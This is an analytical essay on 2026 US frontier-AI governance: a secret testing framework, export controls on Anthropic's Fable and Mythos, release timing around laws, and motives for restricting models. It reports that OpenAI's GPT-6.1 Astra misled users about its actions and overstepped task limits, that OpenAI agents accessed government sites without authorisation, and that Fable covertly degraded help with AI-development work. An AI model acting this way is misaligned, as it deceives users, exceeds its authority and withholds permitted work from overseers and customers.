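Officials finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). White House staff went through it with companies on 4 August. Those who attended agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the administration decided not to publish it. The public and much of the industry therefore don't know which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. Smaller AI companies complained about being left out. The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

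Classifying the cyber test makes sense, since a detailed description of it might help attackers. The reason for keeping the terms of access secret is less clear. Researchers could later check whether companies had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023, but nobody outside the process can do the same for the promises of August 2026. Secrecy also makes the scheme less useful as a template for a law, because most legislators can't copy or criticise terms they haven't seen.

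Congress paid more attention after Anthropic withdrew Fable. Members of both parties asked for information, and Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, said he was preparing a bill to require tests of frontier models for national security risks. An earlier bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte would formally authorise CAISI. But Obernolte was also working with Representative Lori Trahan on a bill that would override state AI laws, and more than 200 state legislators from 42 states urged Congress to oppose the override. In June, Transformer reported that Congress was unlikely to make progress before the November midterm elections. A month later Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI safety law, and Gottheimer complained of "far too much confusion" about the White House's vetting.

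Regulatory pressure came much faster from the executive branch than from Congress. Informal demands, an executive order and a binding directive all came within about ten weeks of the Mythos announcement. The visible response in Congress was letters and draft bills.

### OpenAI's halted release

On 28 September, OpenAI voluntarily held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its researchers found that the model had become worse at staying within the limits of a task and more likely to mislead users about what it had done (Boston 25 News, *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

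The company was already under pressure. It had recently disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation, and had paused training of its most advanced models. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and the company later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The faults Jain described seem enough to explain the delay, though a sceptic might see it as a gesture to show that the industry could police itself. Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* points out that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump in Washington, and the companies had made that kind of promise in August, when they accepted the voluntary framework. But the faults are unflattering to OpenAI, and the announcement fell on 29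 September, the day of its annual developer conference, when it would normally want good news about a new model.

Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but did not see it as a substitute for rules. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process and called for independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits, and remarked that the more companies talk about slowing down, the less seems to change. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which no one would expect a carmaker to sell.

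Barez and Newman-Griffis used OpenAI's halt to argue for outside control, which suggests that voluntary restraint may not weaken the case for a law. But both are academics who were answering a press office's questions, and officials might have drawn the opposite conclusion.

### Did restricting Mythos lead to the order?

Several accounts tie the order of 2 June to Mythos Preview. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) says the order was prompted by models that can find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, and names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Tom's Hardware and The Decoder draw the same connection. But the order itself never mentions Mythos, and the White House's fact sheet says only that growing AI capabilities raise new security concerns.

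These accounts mostly attribute the government's response to what the model could do, rather than to the way Anthropic released it. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) comes closer to blaming the restricted release, which it lists among the developments that made government oversight a more urgent question. But Anthropic restricted the release because of concern about the model's abilities, so the two causes are hard to separate.

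The order's design is better evidence that the restriction mattered. In June the government adopted the arrangement Anthropic had used in April, early access for chosen defenders, with the government first to get access. Anthropic says it worked closely with officials on the order's approach for the ten weeks up to 30 June, starting about two weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. Officials might have thought of the arrangement themselves, and OpenAI was also offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders by May. Still, Anthropic's restriction probably influenced the order's design, even if the government would have issued some order anyway.

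The four interventions of the spring and summer help to test whether the restriction or the capability alarmed officials.

| Model | The company's release plan | The government's response | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Chosen partners only | Asked Anthropic not to expand access | No |
| Fable 5 | General sale, with strong safeguards | Export controls for 18 days | Yes |
| Mythos 5 | Chosen partners only | The same controls, eased after 14 days for some US organisations | Yes |
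| GPT-5.6 | General sale | Asked OpenAI to start with approved partners | No |

Officials intervened every time, whatever the company had planned. This suggests that capability was the main cause, which is consistent with the reason the source gave Axios for limiting GPT-5.6. But the cases aren't independent. By June, officials had spent two months dealing with Mythos Preview, and they might have paid much less attention to GPT-5.6 if Anthropic had never announced that it had a model it would not sell.

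The quarrel between Anthropic and the administration is another possible cause. It began before Mythos Preview and continued afterwards. The White House was annoyed that Anthropic had given more organisations access without telling it. It was particularly annoyed about SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials claimed had ties to China. Anthropic ended SK Telecom's access as soon as the White House asked. A week after the export controls, Transformer still could not say whether the administration had acted out of concern for national security, dislike of Anthropic or both.

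The government imposed both binding measures on Anthropic and only made a request of OpenAI. The quarrel may explain this difference, but timing may too. OpenAI consulted officials before its launch, whereas Anthropic's trouble began when Fable was already in public use. The quarrel also can't explain why the government asked anything of OpenAI.

Restricting a model does not always prevent government intervention. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 but still lost it under the government's controls. Officials had no reported complaint about the partners using it, and the controls seem to have covered it because it shared an underlying model with Fable. Some Glasswing partners kept the older Mythos Preview.

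### If Anthropic had released Mythos openly

If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, the government would probably have responded with something harsher than a request. The closest comparison is Fable, which was on the market for three days before the government forced it off. Anthropic had spent months improving Fable's safeguards, whereas in April it said it still needed to develop adequate ones. A general release then would also have given attackers and defenders the model at the same time, with thousands of flaws still unpatched. The government already had the export controls it used in June, and officials were considering a compulsory review that spring.

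There are reasons to doubt this too. Anthropic told officials in its announcement that the model was dangerous, and they might have been slower to notice an ordinary product launch. They had mostly ignored the large advances of o1 and o3, which were released without such a warning. A model on general sale also has users who will oppose restrictions on it. When the government acted against Fable, security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Meta, argued that losing it hurt defenders more than attackers. Their support did not prevent the controls, but it may have helped end them sooner.

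An invented example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose an open release would have had a 30% chance of leading to a major cyberattack within a few months, and that compulsory licensing would have followed 70% of the time after such an attack but only 10% of the time without one. The overall chance of compulsory licensing is then:

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28

Now suppose that the restriction cuts the chance of an attack to 5%, but that the alarming announcement raises the chance of licensing without an attack from 10% to 15%. The overall chance falls to about 18%:

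0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.15 ≈ 0.18

The restriction would reduce the pressure unless the announcement raised that 15% to about 26% or more. So if an open release risked a serious attack, restricting the model could reduce the pressure even though the announcement frightened people. If the risk was small, as those who doubt Mythos Preview's abilities believe, the announcement may well have done more to cause the order than the restriction did to prevent a worse one.

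It is harder to show that Anthropic's restraint kept the order voluntary. Officials plausibly have less need to compel companies that already limit dangerous models and let the government test them, and the White House wrote in its fact sheet that it would partner with innovators, "not stifle them". But neither the fact sheet nor the order cites any company's restraint as a reason for avoiding compulsion. Trump had revoked Biden's compulsory reporting long before Mythos existed, and technology leaders who feared slower releases had lobbied him just before he cancelled the signing in May. Those two causes would probably have kept the order voluntary even without Anthropic's restraint.

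On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government also showed that it could withdraw a model, Fable, without a licensing law. Mondaq had predicted that companies might find the scheme close to compulsory in practice. Companies deciding whether to take part now had to consider Fable's withdrawal.

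## Release dates and model names as evidence of strategy

When governments don't intervene, a company chooses when to release a model and what to call it. A company trying to avoid regulation might rush to release a model before a law takes effect, or give a powerful model a modest name. Release dates and names are public, so outsiders can look for these patterns without knowing the company's intentions.

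### How often companies release models, and how large the steps are

Releases became much more frequent between 2023 and 2025. The table shows the number of days on which each company released at least one model that Epoch AI has scored on its capabilities index.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
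| Google | 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 8 | 18 | 28 | 19 |

The list leaves out some early models, including the first Claude, so it somewhat exaggerates the growth since 2023. In the first eight months of 2026, the three companies together released models at about the same rate as in 2025, although Anthropic sped up and Google slowed down.

More frequent releases would mean smaller steps if AI improved at a constant pace, but the pace rose too. One way to measure the steps is to count only the models that beat every earlier model on the index when they came out:

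| Period | New records | Average wait | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 4 | 116 days | 1.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 (December 2024) | 2 | 90 days | 6.3 points |
| o1 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 11 | 49 days | 1.8 points |

Steps have not become smaller since 2023. Since o1, records have come more than twice as often as they did before reasoning models, and the average step has been nearly twice as large. The two big steps came in late 2024, with the reasoning models that officials mostly ignored. A single score is often uncertain by two or three points either way, which is more than a typical step, so the averages are more reliable than any one comparison.

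Plotting more releases can also make progress look faster than it was. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* checks for this by drawing straight lines between record-setting models, and its main conclusions hold with or without this adjustment.

These figures are evidence against the claim that companies have been dividing progress into smaller and smaller releases. They are consistent with the weaker claim that frequent releases make each jump smaller than it would be with annual releases. At the recent pace, one release a year would have shown people a jump of about 14 points instead of a small one every seven weeks.

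Competition could produce the same pattern. In November 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released major models within a 12-day period. OpenAI and Anthropic also released models on the same day twice between January 2025 and August 2026. If each had chosen weekdays at random, they would be expected to share about 0.5 release days (16 × 13 ÷ 434). Two matches are weak evidence that companies time some releases with rivals in mind.

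### What a version number tells people

Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of an improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5.0 points higher than Opus 4.5, though a change of decimal sounds like a routine upgrade. Opus 5 scored only 3.9 points higher than Opus 4.8.

OpenAI's decimal-numbered releases also add up to a large gain, which someone waiting for GPT-6 would miss. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, came out 11 months after GPT-5 and scored 11 points higher. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 24 points and took 29 months.

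This shows that a company could obscure a large improvement by giving the model a decimal version number, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic meant to. GPT-5.6 still drew the White House's attention despite its name. After the disappointment over GPT-5, OpenAI also had a simpler reason to use whole numbers sparingly.

### Duties that begin with a release

A company that wanted to avoid new legal duties would have a reason to release a model just before they began.

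| Law | When the duties arise | Main duties | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | When a company first supplies a general-purpose model in the EU | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk also need risk assessments, security measures and incident reports | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | When a company gives outsiders a new or substantially modified frontier model | A public report by the time of release, in which the largest developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | 1 January 2026 |
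| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California, after amendments | Similar reports, and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The audit is yearly, whatever the release dates | Published safety plans, and outside audits from 2028 | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 counts giving partners access to a model as deployment unless they are mainly developing or evaluating it, so releasing a model only to partners who use it for other purposes doesn't postpone the public report. A company might be able to release small upgrades without a new report, because the law doesn't define "substantially modified". In Europe, a company can delay its duties by leaving European customers out of the first stage of a release.

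The EU also gave companies a reason to release models early. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. European Commission guidelines treat later versions built from the same large training run as the same model, so a company could in principle have released an early version in July 2025 and kept the 2027 deadline for its upgrades.

Epoch AI's release dates show no such rush. The table counts the days on which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released models in the 30 days before and the 30 days after each of four dates.

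| Date | Reason to release earlier | 30 days before | 30 days from that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Two more years to comply in the EU | 0 | 3 |
| 1 January 2026 | No SB 53 report | 2 | 0 |
| 1 January 2025 | None, included for comparison | 2 | 1 |
| 2 August 2026 | None, though EU fines became possible | 3 | 1 |

The three companies released nothing on the list in the month before the most important EU deadline. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 three days after the deadline, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. The pattern before SB 53 looks a little more suspicious, but companies also released more in December 2024 than in January 2025, even though there was no law to avoid then. Widening the window from 30 to 60 days gives five releases before SB 53 took effect and four after.

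The small burst of releases in July 2026 shows how release dates can mislead. Releasing a model that month gave no protection from the Commission's power to fine AI companies, which began in August, but someone looking for a motive could easily have taken the burst for a strategy. The timing of OpenAI's release that month, GPT-5.6, depended on talks with the White House.

The absence of a rush doesn't show that companies never time releases around laws, because the duties they could have avoided were modest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, and all three usually published system cards anyway. The absence of a rush before January 2027 wouldn't show it either, because New York and Illinois will mostly require what California already requires, so the largest companies have little reason to hurry.

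Companies have been more open about holding products back from Europe. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but waited until July to offer it in the EU, where Ireland's data protection regulator had wanted more information. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next models that handle both images and text in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Both disputes were mainly about privacy law.

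Holding a model back in this way draws attention to the rules. Europeans who can't get a product may ask their governments to relax the law, so the tactic could reduce regulatory pressure without making anyone less worried about AI. But a delay in Europe is no longer clear evidence that European law caused it, since American export controls cut Europeans off from Fable.

### "Not a frontier model" and "experimental"

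In two disputes in spring 2025, a model's label seemed to excuse the company from publishing safety information. Leading AI companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to report on every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. The promise therefore covered a new model only if it counted as the best available.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the company argued GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many tests. OpenAI released those two models two days later and published a system card for them.

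Epoch AI's scores support OpenAI on the narrow point. GPT-4.1 scored 137.5, about five points below o1, which had been out for four months. But it scored eight points above the latest version of GPT-4o. OpenAI advertised the improvement, saying in its announcement that paid graders preferred websites made by GPT-4.1 to those made by GPT-4o 80% of the time.

A model that isn't the most capable can also have new safety faults. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow misuse. SplxAI had a commercial interest in finding problems, but this kind of result belongs in a system card. A cheaper model can also make an old form of misuse profitable.

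Google's case was harder to defend. In late March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model while calling it state of the art, according to *Gemini 2.5 is the new SOTA*. The public could use it, but Google had not published a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) concluded in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the White House pledge almost certainly covered the model. Google had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

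Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the card "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller technical report would follow once the model was final. Gülen (2025) explains in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. The longer report came out in late June.

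The label therefore let Google release the model to the public while treating it as too unfinished to document. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* objected that without a model card, nobody outside Google could tell whether it had done any safety tests. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust and asking it to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, which would make the word "experimental" irrelevant. Nolan reports that Google said it was keeping its promises and that Britain's AI Security Institute had been among the model's testers.

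Haste explains both episodes about as well as a plan to avoid scrutiny does. OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late, without relying on a special label, and critics found Meta's card for Llama 4 just as thin as Google's. If the labels were meant to keep regulators calm, Google's had the opposite effect. Bankston used the affair to argue that lawmakers should make such reports compulsory, and five months later California did so with SB 53. The law defines a frontier model by the computing used to train it and requires the report by the time of release, so it is not clear that either company's argument would work under it.

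### Why did Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview?

Anthropic cited the model's hacking abilities as the reason for the restriction. Outsiders have suggested at least five other reasons, and several of these explanations could be true at once.

People with no obvious stake in the company found its caution believable. Mint noted that Anthropic built the model, ran the tests and stood to gain from the claims, but said the warning might be right this time, partly because Google, a direct competitor, had joined Project Glasswing. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos described an optimistic case in which AI had gone one step past human ability and the remaining flaws were a "huge but finite pool" that people could find and fix.

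If Anthropic acted from caution, outside testers should have confirmed the abilities, and the restriction should have lasted until the danger fell. Mozilla's results largely support the first prediction, and Gwern's *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory* lists several other outside evaluations, including one by Britain's AI Security Institute. The second is less clear, because Fable went on general sale after nine weeks, with most of the reported open-source flaws still unpatched. By then, however, Anthropic had safeguards it trusted. Fable passed risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that outsiders attacked the safeguards in tests before the launch. Amazon's researchers still got around some of them within days.

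#### Publicity

In April, Schneier (2026, *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*) called the project a publicity move and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's claims. The writer Om Malik, quoted by Reece (2026), also saw publicity in the name Glasswing, which comes from a butterfly with transparent wings, although only chosen partners can see into the project. The AI critic Gary Marcus guessed that the model was "probably not as bad as they say" but acknowledged that he hadn't been able to try it (Marcus, *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*).

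On this view, ordinary models should be able to do much of what Anthropic advertised. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* collects some evidence that they can. The security researcher Stanislav Fort tested eight existing models on a decades-old flaw that Anthropic had highlighted in the operating system FreeBSD, and all eight found it. But researchers in such tests already know which flaw they are looking for. Finding an unknown flaw in a huge program is harder, and building a working attack is harder still. Anthropic probably gained publicity and may have exaggerated, but the tests don't show that it invented the danger.

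#### Scarce computing power

In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, the analyst Ben Thompson argues that Anthropic didn't have enough chips to serve everyone. Every chip running Mythos Preview was unavailable to customers of Anthropic's other models, some of whom were already complaining that Claude had got worse. Selling Mythos through subscriptions, which don't charge for each use, would have added to the shortage. *The Compute Confession* (Pouladian, 2026), an investment newsletter, goes further and says Anthropic had built a model it couldn't afford to run.

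A chip shortage explains why Anthropic might have been comfortable with a small release, but not why it picked partners who maintain important software. A company short of chips should charge a high price and widen access when it gets more chips. Anthropic did plan to charge partners five times the price of its previous best model, after covering the first $100 million of their costs. But a high price alone could have limited demand, without Anthropic choosing its customers.

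#### Protection from copying

Thompson also thinks the restriction protected Anthropic from distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a better one's answers. Limiting who can use the model would make this harder. Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

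If copying was a serious concern, Anthropic should have kept limiting it after the restriction ended. It did so by having Fable also reroute requests that looked like distillation. But Anthropic still put Fable on general sale, where competitors could at least try to copy it, so concern about copying can't have been enough on its own to keep the model private.

#### Rules that burden smaller rivals

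David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He meant that the company was frightening officials into passing rules that would hurt start-ups. Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026.

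If the accusation were true, we would expect Anthropic to support laws that burden small companies more than large ones. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, doesn't fit well, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's support for a legal power to block unsafe releases fits better, since small companies would find it harder to get through a release review. Sacks was also making the accusation months before Mythos Preview existed, so its restricted release can't be what convinced him.

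Fable is better evidence of a conflict with competitors. At launch, Anthropic said it would make the model less useful for developing frontier language models, without telling affected users. In the system card, quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its stated reason was that it didn't want to help other developers build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards.

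The measure angered AI researchers. Futurism reports that Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect said it felt as though Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University told Mint that the measure had met "uniform disdain". Others pointed out that hidden limits would make the model harder to evaluate. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

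Anthropic kept the limits themselves. They applied to customers no matter how good those customers' own safeguards were, while Anthropic could still use its models for its own research. The limits therefore served its commercial interest well, even if the fear behind them was real. Fable's limits on biology are harder to explain as an attack on competitors, because they frustrated paying customers, including a cancer researcher who couldn't get a reply even to "hello", and Anthropic planned to relax them for biologists.

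#### Preparation for a share sale

Commentators have hinted at this motive more than argued for it. Mint reported in June 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading towards IPOs, and that critics had long seen the industry's warnings as marketing. Anthropic filed for its IPO that October.

A company preparing to sell shares would want investors to think it has the best model, and withholding a model as too powerful to sell gives that impression. But it would also want to show revenue, which a general release brings in sooner. Anthropic's annualised revenue had already more than tripled to $30 billion between the end of 2025 and early April, so it had little need to impress investors by withholding a model. The motive is plausible, but it predicts almost nothing that the other motives don't.

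#### Sincerity and self-interest

Thompson concludes that Anthropic believes what it says about safety, and that this is why the arguments work so well for it. He thinks the cautious release of Mythos was justified, but he also calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that each policy the company adopts for safety is also good for business. If he is right, proof that Anthropic's leaders were sincere would not settle whether to trust the policy, because sincere people can be biased towards whatever helps them.

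In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) argue that a democratic society shouldn't let a for-profit company make this choice, whatever its motives. They avoid the question of what those motives are.

### Zuckerberg's case against holding models back

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks delaying releases is dangerous. In an interview reported by The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he said he worried more about a few companies controlling a very capable system than about wide access. He argued that if an AI model can break into computers, everyone should have one to protect their own. Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing* reports that he had written in August 2026 that the United States could lose its lead if its releases slowed by even a month. He still wanted the government to see new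 capabilities early so that it could protect critical systems.

Zuckerberg's argument about defence depends on how fast people can fix software, and Glasswing's record only partly supports it. Companies fixed their own code quickly, but open-source volunteers could not keep up, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Platformer objects that Zuckerberg worries about who controls AI and neglects the possibility that nobody will control it.

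His argument suits Meta's market position as well as caution suits Anthropic's. Meta's best model in August, Muse Spark 1.2, was seven points behind Fable on Epoch AI's index. Thompson had argued in April that Meta should publish its models' weights because free alternatives would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic most. Meta had kept the weights of the first Muse Spark private, but in August it said it would publish those of version 1.2 (Fortune, 2026).

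Zuckerberg also promised an independent board with the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing a model and to review whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). If the board can really say no, it would make Meta's motives easier to judge, because a company that only wanted freedom to release would gain little from such a board.

### Observations that would separate the motives

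All six explanations for the Mythos restriction predict that Anthropic would restrict the model, so the restriction isn't evidence for one over another. How a company designs and ends each stage is more informative.

| What to look at | Expected if the motive is safety | Expected if the motive is strategic | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release criteria | The company publishes them before it tests the model | It decides case by case | Anthropic's published policy did not require the Mythos restriction |
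| Outside testers | They choose their tests and publish what they find | The company chooses the tests and reports totals | Mozilla and Cloudflare gave their own accounts of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic gave only totals for most partners |
| End of a stage | Safeguards pass tests, or defenders finish repairs | A rival releases a model, or the company needs sales | Fable followed new safeguards, with most reported open-source flaws still unpatched |
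| Use inside the company | Strict limits apply there too | Staff use the model freely | Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its partners |
| Who bears the cost | The company gives up sales or slows its own research | Competitors bear most of it | Anthropic gave up sales of Mythos Preview, while Fable's limits on AI development fell on other developers |
| Legal deadlines | Release dates ignore them | Releases bunch just before them | No clear bunching by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google |
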